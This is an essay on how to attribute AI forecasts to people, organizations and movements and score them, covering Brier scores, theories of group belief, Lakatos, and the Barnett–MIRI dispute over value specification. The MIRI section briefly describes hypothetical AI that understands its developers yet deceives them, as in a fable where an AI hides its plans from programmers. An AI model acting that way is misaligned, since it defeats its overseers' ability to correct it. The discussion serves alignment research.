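# Attributing AI forecasts to individuals, organizations and movements

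## What a track-record argument claims, and about whom

In a track-record argument, people compare someone's past forecasts with what happened and draw a conclusion about how far to trust their forecasts now. People make such arguments about fund managers and election pundits. In the public dispute over artificial intelligence, people often use them to dismiss both those who warn of an AI catastrophe and those who said AI would stall, on the grounds that they have been wrong before.

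Track-record arguments appeal to readers because few can check the technical arguments, and because the dispute over AI is largely about what will happen. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how leading proponents and critics of AI argued on the Lex Fridman podcast, traced their disagreements mainly to different causal models and forecasts, and much less to moral conflict. If two camps differ mostly about the future, it is reasonable to ask whose forecasts have been better so far.

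A careful track-record argument makes a narrow claim. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected past technology forecasts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to kill everyone. Garfinkel judged the record mixed at best and concluded that readers should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the risk for a long time. He did not conclude that AI is safe, and he pointed out that many other experts are very concerned. His argument is only about how much weight one man's estimates deserve, given that man's past forecasts. Popular versions usually repeat the forecasts but leave out that they were one person's.

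### One miss, three possible owners

In an invented example, somebody forecasts in January 2023, with 80% confidence, that AI will put half of a country's translation agencies out of business by the end of 2025. When that date arrives, nearly all of them are still operating.

If an economist called Hall wrote the forecast under her own name, the miss counts against her. Readers should trust her only a little less, since anyone who says 80% expects to be wrong one time in five. The miss is most relevant to her other forecasts about AI and jobs, because the same habits of thought presumably produced them, and much less relevant to her opinion of, say, AI and biological weapons.

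Now suppose the forecast had appeared in the annual outlook of the institute where Hall works. The failure would then lie in the institute's procedure: who drafts the outlook, who reviews it and what model they run. If the institute has since replaced the whole team, the old miss is weak evidence about next year's outlook. It is also weak evidence about Hall, who may have argued against the figure in a meeting. Nor does a forecast on Hall's private blog become the institute's because the institute pays her salary. In November 2026, for example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano on "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking in his personal capacity, so if neither event happens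 in that time, it would not count as a miss for OpenAI.

Finally, suppose a columnist writes, "They told us the translators would be finished by 2025." Hall is presumably one of "them", but it is unclear whether her colleagues who disagreed are too. Without a rule for who belongs, nobody can count how many members made the forecast, how many made the opposite one, and how many never thought about translators. The columnist can also add or drop members after seeing the outcome. The reader is left with an impression of a group, but no particular forecaster to trust less. To repair the argument, the columnist would have to name a population and find out what share of it believed the forecast.

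Writers openly generalize from one person to a group. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus started from a single tweet by the physicist Max Tegmark about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He allowed that the tweet might not represent all "doomers", but called it typical of what he had heard from many. He then quoted the essayist Casey Mock, who said the forecasts of "the doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". That is a claim about a proportion, but the quoted passage doesn't give the number of forecasts or the community's membership.

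### From a remark to a score

A forecast here is a claim about the future definite enough that later events can count for or against it. "AI will change everything" is too vague to qualify. Christiano's remark is a borderline case because the events and date are fairly clear, but "a reasonable chance" gives no number, so a person who says it can claim to have been right whatever happens.

Resolution is the decision, by a stated rule, on whether the forecast event happened. It can depend on how the forecast is worded. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, made a much-quoted forecast about radiologists. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that the profession would no longer exist within five years. A social-media post that the same article reproduces says he forecast that radiologists would no longer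 read scans. Both versions were wrong, but if radiologists had kept their jobs talking to patients and left the scans to software, only the forecast about reading scans would have come true.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about eight in ten of them happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot show it. Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated over the year, but those forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

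The usual way to put accuracy into one number comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by shading their real opinions, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one. For yes-or-no questions the modern version, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets it out, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

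Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Hall's forecast about translators scores 0.64, which looks terrible on its own, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. But suppose she made five forecasts at 80% that year and the other four came true. Her average would be (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16, comfortably better than 0.25. An opponent who mentions only the translators forecast says something true but misrepresents her record.

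The score also gives Hall no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of an event is p and she states f, her expected score is p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f², which equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). She controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating either 100% or 60% gives 0.20.

An average score needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's illustration, ten real forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19 on his original scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figures. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, a worse score, so the real forecasters had some skill. Most public statements about AI cannot be scored this way because the people who made them gave no probability. A critic can still record whether each statement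 was right or wrong, but cannot tell a confident error from a cautious one.

### Two labels that opponents often choose

Most of these arguments are about two camps. AI risk concern is the view that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, though people who hold it disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when and how it would happen. AI skepticism is the view that people overstate AI's progress, its effects or its dangers, and skeptics disagree about which of these are overstated.

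The everyday names are less neutral. The AI safety explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* says that "doomer" is often pejorative and covers both people who think extinction highly probable and people, including heads of AI laboratories, who think it plausible enough to be worth some sacrifice to prevent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that political funding groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump had applied the word to the AI safety community at large. People who take the risk seriously also label their opponents. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), written from their side, has "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords and ends with suggestions for reducing skepticism among AI researchers. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the news media either ignore critics of the industry or put them in the "sceptics box".

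The camps also overlap more than one might expect from their names. In 2023 Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). After eight weeks of discussion, the groups still disagreed widely on the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100, with a median of 20% among the concerned and 0.12% among the skeptics. But they gave similar probabilities that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with medians of 88% and 90% respectively. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the name "skeptic" that this group expected AI's abilities to remain limited. One skeptic also objected to the name, writing,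 "I consider that I'm risk concerned".

Other people fit neither label neatly. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, describes a camp of AI ethicists who mostly think the pace of progress is overstated but still want regulation. Marcus thinks forecasts of imminent AGI were wildly off, but he also fears that governments will use unreliable AI in war and get large numbers of people killed.

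### Four kinds of forecast

Statements about AI include at least four kinds of forecast, and a person can be good at one kind and poor at another. Much of the confusion comes from treating them all as the same kind.

Skeptics have made some conspicuous errors about the pace of capability, meaning what AI systems can do and by when. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted further large gains. The 2022 exchange was about whether larger models would manage sums such as two trophies plus one, and GPT-4 managed them. Like Garfinkel's post, Alexander's letter examines the record of a named person, but that person is a skeptic rather than a pessimist. Pessimists have also been wrong about the pace of capability. Garfinkel's list includes Yudkowsky's expectation, from 2001, that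 his own small team would build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010.

AI's economic effects are a separate matter from its technical abilities, as the radiologists show. Hinton now says he was wrong because cheaper reading of scans led hospitals to do more of them, and because he based his picture of the job on one former student who only read scans. The technical half of his forecast has been more accurate, since by his count US regulators have approved something like a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. Hanania makes the same distinction more generally in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He writes that those who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who said it would transform the world have not yet happened. Townhall uses the radiologists to cast doubt on politicians, activists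 and commentators who want AI regulation, but these people made no forecast about radiologists, and many of them are worried about something other than jobs.

The shape of takeoff means how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far stronger, and whether one project or many lead the way. In August 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he was referring to the expectation that a single model would suddenly race ahead of the rest. A person can hold that expectation without fearing catastrophe, and can fear catastrophe without holding it.

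The remaining forecasts concern the probability of catastrophe, which is what most people are arguing about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that estimates among prominent researchers range from Yann LeCun's effectively zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. Hardly any of these forecasts has resolved, and the passing of 2026 refutes very few people. Many of the forecasts run to 2100, and Mother Jones reports that even within the AI safety community, the usual view is that the extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

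Waiting until 2100 may not settle which forecast was better. If there is no catastrophe by then, the skeptics win, because their 0.12% scores almost exactly zero and the concerned group's 20% scores 0.04. But if the chance really was 20%, the world would still avoid catastrophe four times in five, so one question cannot distinguish that world from a safe one. If the catastrophe does come, the concerned group wins by 0.64 to nearly 1, though there may be nobody left to calculate the scores. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar problem when it lists nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming as apocalypses that never arrived. Such a list can only be written in a world where civilization survived, so nearly every prediction on it will have failed. The people who feared overpopulation are also mostly not the people who now fear AI, and Palladium itself grants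 that each prediction needs its own evaluation.

The track records in dispute are nearly always about capability, jobs or takeoff, so somebody has to argue that skill at forecasting these carries over to catastrophe. The evidence for that is thin. Rosenberg and colleagues had their participants search for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift opinions about 2100. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak candidates, and one of the best questions anyone found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. They leave open whether a side that proves right about 2030 has earned trust about 2100.

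Judging a claim like "the doomers were wrong" or "the skeptics were wrong" takes several steps, in order. The first is to decide whether a forecast can belong to a group at all, and on what conditions. The next is to establish the forecast's words, date and author, and to ask how much a short record can show about anybody's skill. Only then does scoring make sense, starting with a single named forecaster, then an organization, then a community through panels and surveys. The choice of spokespeople and the handling of fringe voices come next, since most groups are known by their loudest members. After these steps, one can judge the claim about a whole movement and decide how much trust a person, an organization or a movement has earned or lost through its record.

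## When a forecast can belong to a group

People say that a team believes it will win, a company expects a recession, or "the doomers" expect the end of the world. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. This matters for track records because a critic would need different evidence under each account to show that a group made a forecast.

### Counting the believers

On the simplest account, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. Philosophers call this view summative because it adds up individual beliefs. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, quote Anthony Quinton as its best-known defender. Quinton thought that talk of a group's mind was a metaphor, so saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means only that all or most industrial workers are.

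On this account, a critic can find out what a group forecast by asking its members. That requires a list of members, each with a yes-or-no belief. Suppose five people put the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 5%, 30%, 45%, 48% and 95%. Four of the five think it less likely than not, so by a head count the group doesn't expect it. But three of the five think the chance is close to even or better. The five numbers describe the group much better than "the group believes it" or "the group doubts it" does.

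The summative account also gives odd results for organizations. If thirty of the forty staff at the institute in the translators example privately doubted the forecast in its annual outlook, a head count would imply that the institute never believed what it published. A reader who had relied on the outlook would not accept that as an excuse.

### Committing to a view together

Margaret Gilbert, the philosopher who has done most to oppose the summative account, gives this example. Joe, wanting to say something pleasant, tells Karen that it is a lovely day, and Karen says yes to be agreeable. They then meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her statement seems correct, even if neither she nor Joe privately thinks the day is lovely.

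Gilbert explains this as a joint commitment between Joe and Karen. On her account, the members of a group collectively believe a claim when they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body", which means roughly that they must speak and act as a single believer would. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness to be bound, and normally no member can cancel it alone. If a member denies the claim while speaking as a member, the others have standing to rebuke her, but she can still dissent by saying "Personally, I doubt it." Members can also authorize a leader to commit them, and the leader's statement may then bind people who have never heard of it.

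This account fits official forecasts well. The forecast about translators belongs to Hall's institute because the staff let it stand as the institute's view, or because they had given the director authority to decide. Hall's objections in a meeting don't change that. The account also explains why it matters that Paul Christiano was speaking in his personal capacity and not for OpenAI's board.

But a joint commitment can form without any member personally believing the claim (Andersen 2017). Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, therefore argues that Gilbert has described acceptance, not belief, because a group adopts such a view as a means to its goals. Gilbert and Pilchman reply with the example of six strangers in a stuffy train compartment. One complains about the air, the rest agree, and at that moment they become a group with a shared view. No group existed beforehand that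 could have chosen the view to serve its goals.

The reply may work for strangers on a train, but Wray's description still plausibly fits many organizations. An AI company can publish an early date for human-level AI to attract investors, and a campaign group can publish one to attract donors. If the date passes without the event, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the organization judged poorly or chose a date that suited its publicity. Either way, the outsider has some reason to trust the organization's next official date less.

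Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection, that an account of group belief should allow for groups to lie. Dunn's review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups*, published under the same title, begins with her example, the claim that Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes. To lie, a company must state something it believes to be false. If the directors could make the company believe that cigarettes are safe just by agreeing to treat this as its view, then the company would have been sincere.

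*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out two conditions in Lackey's own account. A significant percentage of the group's operative members (roughly, those whose role gives them a say in its decisions) must believe the claim, and their reasons must be coherent when combined. Suppose half of a laboratory's leadership expects human-level AI by 2030 because larger language models will be enough, while the other half thinks language models will never get there and expects a different method to succeed by then. They agree on the date, but their reasons conflict, so the laboratory fails the second condition and has no belief about the date on Lackey's account. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, at least half of the leadership will have been right by luck.

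Defenders of joint commitment have answered her, and *Group belief reconceived* (2022) amends the account so that it distinguishes beliefs from lies. A critic can score an official forecast without settling this debate, because the critic needs to show only that the organization issued it. A charge of dishonesty depends on whether the organization believed the forecast, so it requires evidence from inside the organization.

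### Putting the question to a vote

Many groups form their views by a procedure such as a vote. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a sensible procedure can give a group contradictory views even when each member's views are consistent. Their first example was a court of three judges deciding a breach of contract case, but the same problem can arise when three people make a forecast about AI.

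| | Human-level AI will exist by 2030 | Such AI could not be controlled | There will be uncontrollable human-level AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A accepts both premises and so accepts the conclusion. B expects human-level AI by 2030 but thinks people could control it. C thinks it would be uncontrollable but doesn't expect it by then. Each reasons correctly, yet two of the three accept each premise and two reject the conclusion. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

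Suppose that 2030 ends without human-level AI. A critic says that the group was wrong, because it had accepted both premises and so forecast uncontrollable AI by 2030. A defender says that the group was right, because two of the three rejected that forecast. Both describe the votes accurately, but the group never chose whether the votes on the premises or the votes on the conclusion should settle its view. C, who worries more than anyone but A about controlling a future AI, has made no mistake.

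When a conclusion depends on three or more premises, every member of a group can reject it even though a majority accepts each premise. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two agree that the danger is serious, two that the device works and two that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three reject the sacrifice because each rejects a different premise. Similarly, a writer who assembles "what the doomers believe" or "what the skeptics believe" from a camp's most popular claims may produce a position that nobody holds.

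Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments, including everything that follows from them, while also meeting three conditions:

- it works for any combination of consistent individual views;
- it gives every member equal weight;
- it decides every proposition by the same rule, looking only at who accepts that proposition.

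A group has to give something up to keep its judgments consistent. It can let a director decide, or vote only on the premises and deduce the rest. It can also require a large enough supermajority, which for three propositions means more than two-thirds, but then A, B and C would need unanimity and would endorse nothing in the table. Majority voting also gives consistent results if the members can be placed on a single scale so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. A, B and C cannot be placed this way, because B and C disagree with A about different things, although people often picture the AI debate as a single scale with doomers at one end and skeptics at the other.

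List and Pettit deal only with yes-or-no judgments, but probabilities raise a similar problem. The second premise becomes the chance that human-level AI would be uncontrollable if it arrived by 2030. If each "yes" to a premise is replaced with 90% and each "no" with 10%, A gives the conclusion 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, while B and C each give it 9%, for an average of 33%. But the average for each premise is about 63%, and multiplying those averages gives 40%. A critic could quote either number as the group's forecast. An organization can adopt a rule in advance for which number to use, but a movement has no such rule, so an outsider who reports its view has in effect chosen one for it.

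### When a miss reaches the core argument

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos assigned predictions to research programmes rather than to individuals or groups. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) argued that scientists test a series of theories, which he called a research programme. In his account, the theories share a "hard core" of claims, which scientists protect, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails.

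His example is an imaginary planet that strays from the orbit Newton's laws predict. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravity and proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling the first one off course. If telescopes cannot find it, he proposes that a cloud of dust hides it, and if a satellite finds no dust, he questions the theory behind the satellite's instruments. Each move is logically permissible because the core and the auxiliary assumptions together imply the prediction. When the prediction fails, at least one of them must be false, but the failure doesn't show which.

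Lakatos called a programme progressive if each revision makes further claims that observation could contradict, and if at least now and then some of those claims turn out to be true. He called it degenerating if its supporters only reinterpret their words to explain away a failed prediction. The hidden planet is a respectable proposal because astronomers can work out where to point a telescope to check it.

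The same division applies to arguments about AI. Suppose someone's core argument is that AI far more capable than people, with aims its developers did not intend, would probably cause a catastrophe. If she also assumes that such AI will exist by 2027, she gets a forecast with a date. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, the date was wrong, but someone who accepts the same core argument and expected such AI in 2060 has not yet made a failed forecast. A skeptic's core argument might be that systems trained to predict text cannot reason reliably. If he also assumes that adding up trophies takes reliable reasoning, he gets the forecast that GPT-4 disproved. He can still keep his core argument by deciding that such sums were a poor test.

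Each of them is entitled to a revision. But both programmes are degenerating if she then moves the date every two years, he finds a harder test every time a model passes the last one, and neither ever makes a forecast that surprises the other side and comes true.

How much a missed forecast counts against a core argument depends on how strongly the argument supported the forecast. Suppose an event had an 80% chance if the core argument is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the event doesn't happen, the odds on the argument should fall to two-fifths of what they were, because the chance of a miss was 20% if the argument is true and 50% if it is false. Someone who gave the argument a 50% chance should now give it about 29%. But if the event had a 50% chance either way, the miss is not evidence for or against the argument, even if it embarrasses the forecaster.

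Nobody knows these percentages for real arguments about AI, but a critic can make a rougher check by looking at what other people who accepted the same core argument were forecasting before the outcome. If most of them derived the same date from the argument, the miss counts against the argument. If one person gave that date and the others gave dates spread across the century, the miss counts mainly against that person's assumption. If most of them gave the same date for reasons unrelated to the core argument, perhaps because it was fashionable, the miss counts against their judgment but not much against the argument.

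Lakatos favored patience. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5, and by 1860 some had abandoned the claim as baseless. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that substances chemists cannot separate may still be mixtures of atoms with different weights, and Prout's programme recovered. The story is a good reason not to abandon an argument after one failed prediction, but people who are simply wrong can cite it too. Lakatos sets no deadline after which supporters must give up, and he says an experiment may look decisive only decades later.

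People used to say both that Marxism is irrefutable and that it has been refuted. Lakatos explained that the first claim was about the research programme and the second was about a particular theory. The claim that "doomerism has been refuted" needs the same distinction. One person's theory that included a date may well have been refuted, while other versions with the same core have not yet been tested.

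### A test for four cases

A critic can use these accounts to score forecasts without deciding which is the true theory of group belief. The kind of forecaster determines what the critic may attribute to it.

| Forecaster | What the critic must show | What the critic may attribute |
|---|---|---|
| A person | She made the forecast | A forecast |
| A body with a sign-off procedure | The body approved the forecast by that procedure | An official position |
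| A surveyed population | Its members answered a question about the event | A distribution of forecasts |
| A movement with no membership | Identified members made the forecast | Only those members' forecasts |

A group's official position includes only what the group has approved. Suppose a board approves one report with the claim that human-level AI is near and another with the claim that nobody knows how to control it. A critic should not attribute a forecast of catastrophe to the board unless the board has a rule of accepting whatever its reports jointly imply. Similarly, survey majorities for two separate claims do not show that a majority holds both, so researchers have to ask respondents about the combination.

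A signed open letter helps attribute a forecast to a movement, because it identifies people who endorsed the same text. It commits them only to that text, and it does not commit sympathizers who never signed. If someone defines the movement's population and surveys it, the movement can be treated like any other surveyed population.

The strongest objection is that if every wrong forecast is attributed to some individual, a movement can benefit from alarming or soothing forecasts without being held responsible for the wrong ones. Movements recruit, raise money and press for laws on the basis of what they predict. Gilbert's account supports the objection, because the strangers on the train needed no membership list or procedure to form a shared view. Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, applied joint commitment to physicists working on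 string theory, and suggested that members' obligations to one another may hold back new ideas. Wray (2024) replies that the weight of the evidence is the main constraint on how scientific communities revise their beliefs. But if physicists can commit themselves informally to a theory, people who worry about AI, or who dismiss that worry, can presumably do the same with a forecast.

A group can commit itself to a forecast, and a critic who thinks one has done so should look for the signs that Gilbert describes. Members may rebuke one another for publicly denying the forecast, and dissenters may take care to say that they are speaking only for themselves. If so, the critic has a case for attributing the forecast to the people who behave this way, though they may be a much smaller group than the movement. The claims most likely to pass this test for a whole movement are too vague to score,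 such as that AI could be very dangerous or that the industry exaggerates.

The objection is right that somebody should answer for a failed forecast that moved money or votes. Usually somebody can, since a named organization ran the campaign and named people wrote its material. The rule also applies to successes. "The doomers" cannot be collectively blamed for a wrong forecast about 2027 or credited with a right one about how fast AI would improve, and skeptics who never forecast anything get no credit for the fact that radiologists kept their jobs.

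## Establishing what was predicted, and by whom

People usually see old forecasts about AI quoted in someone else's argument, often shortened and without the surrounding text. A critic therefore has to establish what was predicted, and by whom, before scoring it, and sometimes finds that the original contained no forecast.

### From a quotation to a forecast

The critic should start with the original text or recording, check its date, and read or listen to enough of it to see what question the speaker was answering. The date matters because people change their minds. People also edit web pages after publishing them, so an archived copy from the time is better than the current page.

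The next step is to decide whether the statement was a forecast. Hall's sentence about translation agencies was one, because she said how likely the closures were and by when. If she had described an imaginary town where the last agency shuts, to explain how automation spreads, that would have been an illustration, which nobody could refute by pointing out that no such town exists. If she had presented the closures as one of several ways the next three years might go, that would have been a scenario, which a critic could score only if she had also said how likely it was.

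Conditional forecasts cause more trouble. Suppose Hall had written that if the government stopped paying for human translators, there was an 80% chance that half the agencies would close by the end of 2025. If the government keeps paying, the fair course is to leave the forecast out of her record. A critic who drops the "if" gives her a score of 0.64 for something she never said. If she had put the chance of the government stopping at 40%, and had thought the agencies safe otherwise, her overall probability would have been 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, which scores about 0.10. Leaving such forecasts out lets people avoid being wrong by attaching conditions that nobody expects to hold, though they don't build a record of success that way either.

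If the speaker gave a probability, the critic should use it. If she used a phrase, the critic should score both the lowest and highest probabilities a reasonable listener could take it to mean. Christiano's "a reasonable chance" might mean anything from 5% to 50%. If neither of the disasters he described happens, he scores 0.0025 at 5% and 0.25 at 50%, a hundredfold difference that depends entirely on how the listener interprets the phrase. Sometimes the speaker has given a number elsewhere, which narrows the range. A word like "hard" is worse, because it doesn't give the probability of any event.

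The critic should also note whether the speaker spoke for herself or for an organization, and whether and when she withdrew the statement. A withdrawn forecast still counts as a miss if it was wrong, but withdrawing it a year before the deadline because of new evidence is better than waiting for the outcome.

Critics often cite a statement against people who did not make it. To justify this, they need contemporaneous evidence that those people agreed with it, such as a signature or an approving reply, and silence is not enough. They also need to check exactly what those people agreed with.

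### What MIRI is supposed to have predicted

A dispute about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how difficult these steps can be. People at MIRI study alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a man in a wheelchair who wants to get his mother out of a burning building. The man has an "Outcome Pump", a machine that makes any outcome he specifies more likely. It doesn't understand English, so he sets it to increase the distance between his mother and the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He also cared about her life, her health and many other things, but he left them out of the wish.

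Anyone can now describe the burning building to a language model such as GPT-4 and get a sensible answer that doesn't involve explosives. Some people concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected AI to lack this kind of common sense, and that they had been wrong.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, rejects that reading. A note at the top of his post asks readers, above all, not to take him as saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. His own claim is that MIRI people expected two separate things to be hard:

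- obtaining an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
- getting an AI to care about maximizing that function.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 shows that the first is easier than they had suggested. He doesn't claim that anyone has solved the second.

Barnett distinguishes the function from mere understanding of human values because an AI could understand those values and still lie about them or stay silent. Programmers could read the function's answers and build them into another system. He thinks GPT-4 is probably on the way to being such a function, because it gives reasonable answers when people ask which outcomes are good, and it generally does what they mean.

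Barnett's main evidence is a 2016 paper on value learning and a 2017 talk, both by Nate Soares of MIRI. In the paper, Soares wrote that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In the talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He also said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the AI's choices to the result, which Barnett takes to be two problems.

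Barnett also cites a page on Arbital, a reference site that covered alignment. The page describes a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. According to the page, having that function "probably solves the whole problem", but by 2017 no formal proposal for getting it had survived criticism.

### How Bensinger and Yudkowsky replied

Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky, restored the context of each quotation. He argued that the sentence from Soares's paper was about finding the part of an AI's model of the world that represents a person's preferences and making that part the AI's goal. The connection would have to survive as the AI came to model the person as cells and atoms. Soares had warned in the paper's abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

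Barnett had also cited a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky told a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. Bensinger pointed out that this AI speaks English and asks the programmers whether it may inject people with heroin. It later works out that they would disapprove of its plans and hides the plans from them, so its failure does not come from poor understanding.

Bensinger also questioned what the function would add, since programmers can already ask a person whether an outcome is good. Barnett replied that having the function in a computer is considerably more useful than asking a person, and later explained that developers can use it to give another AI feedback during training. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said even a perfect device for rating outcomes might only simplify some approaches to alignment, and those would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make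 an AI aim at anything.

In 2024 Yudkowsky said his 2007 essay was about how much information an AI's preferences would have to contain before a very powerful AI delivered what people want. He put the amount somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits. He said the essay did not claim that getting this information into the preferences was difficult, and its argument left open the possibility that people could do it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. It also did not claim that an AI would lack the information. If someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict human responses to the essay's burning building example, he said, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

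He relies on the distinction between what an AI can predict and what it wants. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda made the same point with an example from biology. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraceptives.

### Which parts the old texts can settle

The dispute is partly about the phrase "value specification". Barnett could not find a short definition from MIRI, so he took one from an Arbital page that Bensinger called a three-sentence stub. Bensinger said that MIRI had reluctantly adopted the phrase in 2014 for the part of alignment that remains once people can make an AI reliably maximize something simple, such as the amount of diamond in the universe. He admitted that MIRI's usage had probably confused people. Barnett complained that Bensinger, Soares and Yudkowsky had all responded to a claim he had explicitly disavowed.

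Readers of Barnett's post did not all see the same version. He later added a paragraph on the difference between specifying values and understanding them, though he says the original already made the point. The passage Bensinger quotes has only a sentence about GPT-4 telling good outcomes from bad. The current page adds that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions", so someone who sees only that page could think Bensinger had ignored this claim.

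After Barnett explained the distinction again, Bensinger said he now saw it but didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. By then they were disagreeing about MIRI's past views as well as about wording.

It is also unclear whose history this is. By "MIRI people" Barnett means Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, and he acknowledges that their views differ in detail. He discusses *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, which Bensinger wrote in 2013, before working at MIRI. Bensinger now thinks that some of it is false or confusing. Barnett only assumes that Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital page. Among the texts he cites, the technical agenda has the best claim to be the institute's official position. A critic who combines these texts into "what MIRI predicted" has to assume that each of the three accepted what the others wrote. Bensinger and Yudkowsky make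 a similar assumption when they say what MIRI never believed.

The old texts are enough to reject the common reading that they predicted AI would fail to understand people. Soares's abstract, the fable about smiles and the technical agenda all describe AI that understands people and still does not do what they want.

Barnett's narrower claim is harder to judge. He has good evidence that people at MIRI thought, and said, that it would be hard to write down what humans value. The agenda calls writing it out in full "implausible if not impossible". But the agenda also proposes that AI systems learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognize cats, so a system that did this would not contradict the agenda. The Arbital page may also refer to a far more demanding function than one that matches ordinary human judgment. Barnett grants that this is possible, but he thinks his own reading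 fits better because Yudkowsky has said that people don't need perfect alignment to survive.

Neither side has a text from before GPT-4 about how well an AI far short of superintelligence would judge outcomes, or how much that would help. Yudkowsky's confidence about superintelligences doesn't show what he expected of weaker systems. Bensinger argued that if poor language ability had been a large part of MIRI's case, someone could easily find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so in the past 20 years. That is some evidence for his side, but much of the relevant discussion was apparently in conversation, and Yudkowsky has said he wishes somebody had archived it.

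The clearest error in the dispute is about timing. Barnett quotes a comment in which Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would be as good at language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Such an admission is more credible than a denial because it goes against the speaker's interest. Barnett also cites a 2010 exchange in which a commenter wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said."

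Yudkowsky's reply is an endorsement from the time, which is what a critic should look for. The commenter's sentence seems to put language close to the last thing AI would master when it is read alone, but he went on to compare the problem to chess. He said computers had taken a few decades to go from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters, and he doubted that going from English to controlling the Earth would take as long. If Yudkowsky endorsed that, the forecast is still unresolved.

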